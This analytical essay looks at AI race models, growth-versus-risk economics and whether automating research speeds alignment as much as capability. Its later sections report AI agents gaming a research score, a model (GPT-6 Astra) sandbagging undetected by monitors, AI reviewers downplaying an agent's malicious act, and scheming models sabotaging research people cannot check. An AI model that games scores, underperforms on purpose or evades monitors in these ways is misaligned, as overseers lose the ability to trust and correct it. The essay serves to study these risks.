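The deadline Gan's lab faces stands in for a rival, but unlike the rivals in race models, it doesn't react to what the lab does. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built one of the earliest race models in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability $s$. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get $1 - e$, where $e$ is how much they mind losing. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

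Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by $\Delta$. If the leader is too careful, the follower will cut its own precautions and overtake. The safest level the leader can afford is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and $e = 1$, that means a 70% chance of disaster. If losing costs the follower only half as much, the chance falls to 40%. With no lead at all, each team keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any precautions. In this model, sharing the gains from AI can reduce risk without a single extra alignment researcher.

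More teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about rivals. Openness may therefore make an unregulated race worse, which seems awkward for people who want labs to disclose more, but it may also be essential to an agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper on races, cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

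*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

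Extra resources always bring AGI forward. They can also make it safer if there are fewer firms than that critical number, because firms spend some of them on safety, but with more firms they make it more dangerous. A government that gave every lab free chips to encourage alignment work might therefore reduce safety, unless it could control how the labs used them. A credible promise by one firm to go slower works better, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry.

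*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance their capabilities. The level of capability that is safe rises over time, and the danger grows as firms go beyond it. Faster safety progress makes it easier for both firms to hold back. But even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms possibly could, racing remains a stable outcome, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to. So in this model, alignment research makes an agreement to hold back easier to keep, but the firms still need the agreement.

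*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players tended to copy their rival's previous choice between safe and unsafe development. This lends a little support to the assumptions about how people behave in a race, but it doesn't show how much danger real precautions remove, because the experimenters set the risks themselves.

### What growth is worth

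Growth models compare the risk from AI with the prosperity it could bring. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; final version 2024) supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. In the model, society should stop using it when another year of growth is worth less than the lives it puts at risk. With these numbers, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption (the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk). In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about six times annual consumption.

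How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it loses value slowly, as with the logarithmic utility common in economics, society should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, society shouldn't start in either case.

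Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. In a second version, with a single risk taken at the start and the faster decline in the value of wealth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much money can improve a life. If AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk is 29%.

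Jones acknowledges that this leaves out safety research, and that waiting for it could be best. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of pausing for safety work and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, since people who wait still get richer.

In the later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best safety budget is 15.8% of GDP every year, even with no weight on future generations. Across 10 million runs with varied assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in a third of the runs the best budget was zero.

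Jones's calculation seems to compare one year of spending with the benefits of ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and since Jones values a life at roughly 120 years of average income, the reduction is worth only 0.4 years. If we count all ten years of spending, the optimal amount under the same equations is zero at a 1% risk and 15.8% of GDP at a 10% risk. A very large budget can still make sense, but only to someone who thinks the risk is several times greater than Jones assumed. Many AI researchers think it is, according to the survey by Grace and colleagues.

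Lashkari argues in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that nobody knows quite what safety spending would buy. Most proposed safety measures also affect how fast AI develops, so society can't choose its safety budget and the pace of development separately. Lashkari put all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, so the field could hardly absorb sixteen times that amount in safety research alone.

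In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner estimate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a low risk of doom. They compare risky AI with AI that is certain to go well, so their figure is a ceiling on what people should pay for complete safety. It doesn't show that research could achieve complete safety at that price.

### Whether faster growth can make the world safer

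In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that speeding up technology can lower the total risk of catastrophe. Some dangers, such as existing nuclear weapons, continue for as long as technology stays at a given level. If such a danger carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year and a protective technology would end it in 100 years, the total risk is 39%. Doubling the speed of progress brings the protection in 50 years and cuts the total to 22%. Richer societies are also willing to give up more for safety, so risk may rise at first and fall later.

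Other dangers come from the act of inventing something. Doing a risky experiment ten years earlier doesn't change its danger, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). But if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, going faster adds risk. For example, if yearly danger rises with the square of the rate, doubling the rate quadruples the yearly danger but halves the number of years, so the total danger doubles. According to the newer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

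This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but a weak one for putting more effort into AI capability. It concerns acceleration across every sector, which brings protective technologies forward along with dangerous ones. Moving researchers from alignment to capability speeds up the dangerous technology and delays the protective work. In Gan's model, which includes dangers of both kinds, slowing capability research is still better in many cases because it gives safety knowledge time to build up.

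*Summary*, an account of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, also objects that the 2020 version of the growth model ties risk to how much people consume, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. Without that link, the model gives little reason to expect risk to fall as societies get richer.

### How to measure the return

The models disagree about a great deal, but each puts in by hand what a unit of safety effort achieves:

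| Model | Assumed effect of safety effort |
|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | A team with safety level $s$ avoids disaster with probability $s$ |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | The safe level of capability rises at a set speed |
| Jones | One year's GDP removes half of the removable risk |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | A permanent yearly payment removes all the risk |
| Gan | A 12-month pause cuts a 75% risk to 40% |

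*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents another race model, in which every player has the same fixed rate of safety learning. The paper suggests letting that rate depend on investment, with diminishing returns, but someone would still have to find out how fast the returns diminish.

The size of the right budget depends almost entirely on how much safety spending reduces risk. In Jones's equations, making that spending five times less effective cuts the optimal budget from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Gan's comparison between funding sources is more robust, since its result is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 5%. But if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as assumed, slowing capability research no longer reduces danger more than taking the same compute from customers. The conclusion that more rivals mean more risk assumes even less, only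 that precautions help and that they slow a lab down.

Gan lists four things that someone would have to measure to test the model: compute used for research, compute used for customers and left idle, progress in capability, and the rate at which particular safety work reduces assessed danger. A lab could start on the last of these with an experiment. It would train several copies of one model with different amounts of alignment compute, then test them for serious violations using monitors that played no part in the training. Here are two invented results:

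| Alignment compute | Violation rate if returns hold up | Violation rate if returns run out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 units | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 16 units | 0.2% | 0.68% |

Each fourfold increase in effort halves the violations in the middle column, so the lab has good reason to keep going. If its results look like the right-hand column, where more of the same work barely reduces violations, the lab should look for a different method. Ten thousand test tasks per copy would produce between 20 and 80 violations in each cell, enough to tell the two patterns apart.

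An experiment like this measures the return on applying a known method, but the return on looking for new methods takes years to appear. Funders could estimate it by choosing at random among proposals of similar quality and later comparing what the funded and unfunded applicants achieved. Anthropic's recent transfer of capability researchers to safety could also provide some evidence, if the company records what they produce and how long they take to become useful.

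The hardest step is inferring the risk of catastrophe from violations in tests, because nobody can observe catastrophes repeatedly. Alignment work might remove 90% of ordinary cheating but none of the rare scheming that could lead to a loss of control, or it might teach models to hide both. Researchers could at least check whether methods that reduce mild violations also reduce the most severe ones on record.

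The amount of effort now going into alignment is uncertain. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The White House accord of September 2026 requires companies to monitor their models and hire auditors, but it doesn't require them to devote a set amount of compute to safety research.

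## Will automated research help alignment as much as capability?

If AI systems will soon do most alignment research, it may make sense to leave some of it for them. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as fast within two years. A routine project that takes ten months today would then take one. But people have to do some of the work beforehand, above all finding out whether they can trust the AI's research. Someone who expects a handover soon could therefore conclude either that human effort matters less now or that it matters more now than it will later.

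The speed of alignment research relative to capability research also matters. Suppose the first really dangerous model is two years away, and AI then doubles the pace of capability research, so the model arrives in one year. Alignment researchers must then work twice as fast to finish the same amount in time. If AI makes them only 1.5 times as fast, they finish 18 months' worth of work instead of 24, so the world is less prepared even though every alignment researcher is more productive.

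### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements use an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

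Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The estimate therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be a grading error, but the exact share is less certain.

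A share of work is also different from a speed-up. If researchers did all their tasks one after another and Claude finished its 26% instantly, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times.

Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the training code for a small AI model while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

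Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A judge that could see how each session ended preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

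### METR's estimate of the speed-up

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until late October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was growing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speedup was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

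Other ways of analysing the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR also found that AI on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but a company that wanted to hide something would give the same one. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to report that the redactions mattered, so its estimate is still much better evidence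 than Anthropic's own account. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

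- Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half the growth and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
- Finding better algorithms takes labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, research speed is proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$. With $C$ unchanged, a speed-up of two to three times needs four to nine times the labour.
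- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today may be about ten times what people alone would supply.

Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

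Some informed people expected a much smaller speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as employees working at four times their normal speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so forecasts may not improve soon.

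METR measured only capability, so its figures don't show whether alignment research has sped up too.

### Why capability research may speed up first

Capability researchers usually have quick, clear scores that AI systems can learn from and that developers can use to check the AI's work. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, tries to estimate how much this matters by predicting which fields of AI research would first progress ten times as fast because of AI.

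The author rated five areas of safety research and five of capability research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means easiest to speed up. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT gave ratings too, and the author's own counted five thirds as much as theirs. Averaging the five areas on each side gives:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
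| Short of labour more than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Capability research scores higher overall, but the scores for capability and alignment areas overlap. Testing for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78) both score above research on better pretraining algorithms (5.37), which needs a lot of compute. Alignment theory has the lowest score, 4.04.

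The forecast's ranking is fairly robust to changing any one weight, although the author, who spent about a week on it, warns that the conclusion is sensitive to the weights. Capability would stay narrowly ahead even if feedback had no weight, and the weight on compute would have to more than double, to about 5.4, before safety overtook it. The ratings are a bigger weakness because they are guesses, and chatbots trained on the same online discussions may share the author's assumptions. The forecast also leaves out how easily researchers can divide work among many agents, and the possibility that AI speeds up every field at nearly the same time.

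In Cotra's model, labour and compute matter equally, so ten times the labour makes algorithmic research about 3.2 times as fast. If labour accounted for 80% of progress in some part of alignment research, the same increase would make that part about 6.3 times as fast ($10^{0.8}$). Cheap AI labour should therefore help most where people are the scarce input, as long as the AI can do the work well.

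A commenter on the forecast adds that capability research may get harder to score. Someone improving an AI that works on week-long tasks has to wait a week to see how well the AI did, or rely on a faster proxy. Many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. The argument seems right for research on longer and more open-ended tasks, but it doesn't apply to research on making training cheaper, where researchers can hold the model's ability fixed and measure the cost.

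### AI agents on an alignment problem

Researchers can also score progress in parts of alignment research. They can measure how often a model cheats, flatters its users or misreports its reasoning, and then try to lower the rate. In April 2026, Anthropic reported the first such project that Claude had carried out from start to finish.

The problem was how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The strong model learns from the weak model's imperfect judgements, and researchers measure how much of its ability comes through. If the weak model scores $w$, the strong model scores $c$ when it learns from correct answers, and it scores $s$ when it learns from the weak model, then

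$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

With $w = 60\%$ and $c = 80\%$, for example, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this. According to The Decoder, each had its own workspace, a shared forum, access to a server that scored its attempts, and a deliberately vague starting direction. The agents proposed ideas, tested them and shared their findings. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. That is about ten times the hours the two people worked, but the agents could work in parallel and around the clock.

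The gains didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic also found that the agents had gamed the score in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. Nine agents spent hundreds of hours optimising the recovered gap, which was a proxy for how well a supervision method works in general. The gains may have transferred poorly because the agents found tricks suited to one set of models and data, or because methods for small models often fail on large ones.

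In the speed test, code that runs 52 times as fast and passes its checks is very close to what the engineers wanted, but a high score on the supervision problem was only a stand-in for something nobody can measure yet. So alignment research can be harder to automate than capability research even when it has a clear score.

Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical on problems whose outcomes researchers can grade, and that the bottleneck is now designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. One experiment with weak transfer does not quite support the first conclusion. The second is more convincing, because people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the difficulties arose from that rule.

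### Research that people can't check

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they run experiments or check proofs. In conceptual research, they can do little except think about it, as in philosophy, where people have a poor record of reaching agreement. Capability research includes a lot of number-go-up work. Much alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual, such as working out whether evidence from today's models applies to a superintelligence.

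Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the experimental part. His goal is what Jan Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be easier than aligning a superintelligence, and it would speed up the work that follows. He would first automate the research that people can check, and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest.

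For example, researchers who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3 could train a model on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. They could do the same with alignment questions of increasing difficulty.

This fails if the model is scheming, because it could do honest work at the levels people can grade and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith compares this to a manager who checks an employee's code and may catch innocent mistakes but miss a bug hidden on purpose. A scheming model could also hold back good ideas. OpenAI has already found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing.

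*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the usual plan, in which agents build a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use) for each new generation of agents. People hand over the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that even without scheming, honest agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety case. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so neither the agents nor the people checking them may notice a mistake.

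Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to, because reviewers can share blind spots. If ten reviewers each miss 30% of flaws independently, only about six flaws in a million get past all of them. But if all the reviewers are blind to the same 10% of flaws, at least 10% get through, however many reviewers there are. Shared blind spots may be why two AI reviewers in a row played down an agent's malicious act in the Hugging Face investigation.

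One reply to Carlsmith is that people can usually verify a flaw once an AI points it out, but can't verify an AI's assurance that there are no others. Carlsmith answers that capability research has the same problem. Nobody can confirm that an AI has suggested the best design for a model, but researchers can still test the designs it suggests. That is true, but missing a flaw in a safety case could mean losing control of the system, which is much worse than wasting some compute because a better design was missed.

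Another reply is that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Developers can fall back on measures such as revenue, and they can usually try again after a failed training run. Carlsmith accepts this possibility, which is one reason he thinks slowing capability work remains extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds.

### What people could prepare now

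If these arguments are right, the most valuable human work today is whatever makes AI research on alignment easier to check. That includes designing evaluations that are hard to game, and training small models with known faults so that agents can practise finding them. The January forecast also recommends writing detailed research proposals, since agents are better at carrying out a plan than at coming up with one. Researchers could publish their notes and failed experiments as well, because alignment is a young field with few examples for AI to learn from.

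It is less clear how much priority theory should get. Theory seems to be the last kind of research AI will do well, which is a reason for people to do it now. But a theoretical result is useful only if it comes before the decisions that depend on it, and those decisions come sooner if progress is twice as fast. Running routine experiments by hand is the easiest work to postpone, unless a later evaluation depends on the results.

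### Whether labs would assign AI labour to alignment

AI labour removes one of the main obstacles to a large shift towards alignment, the years it takes to hire and train people. A lab can move AI agents from capability research to alignment in a day. The work would then be limited less by money than by the supply of problems with trustworthy scores and of people to check the results. At $18,000 each, 1,000 projects like the weak-to-strong experiment would cost $18 million.

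Agents still need chips, and every chip they use for alignment could instead speed up work on the next model or serve customers. The January forecast's ratings for companies' incentives, 9.1 for capability and 4.0 for safety, are one person's guess aided by chatbots, but they fit how labs divide compute now. If a lab gives alignment 6% of its AI labour and that labour grows tenfold, alignment and capability both get ten times as much as before.

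Like alignment researchers, companies that want AI to design products or find medicines have to judge work without a simple score. Carlsmith therefore expects them to put a lot of effort into evaluation, and some of their methods should carry over to alignment. But he also sees a problem of timing, because during a rapid takeoff labs may automate capability research first and turn to the other sciences only when their models are far more powerful and more likely to scheme.

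Competition makes restraint harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Yet The Decoder reports that Anthropic is very uncertain whether anyone could solve alignment if AI came to improve itself, limited only by compute. Rare faults might become more frequent and less understood with each generation. A company that believes this has a strong reason to put AI labour into alignment before AI can improve itself that way.

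Outsiders can't yet see how Anthropic divides its compute between capability and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to bring in will monitor the split.

The January forecast suggests a simple commitment to use each new model only for safety research for its first month. This would fit within Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which need not rule out using the model for alignment work. But a lab understands a model least when the model is new, so it would be relying on alignment research from the system it had the least reason to trust. The lab could start with problems whose answers people can check, and use the results to judge whether to trust the model with harder ones.
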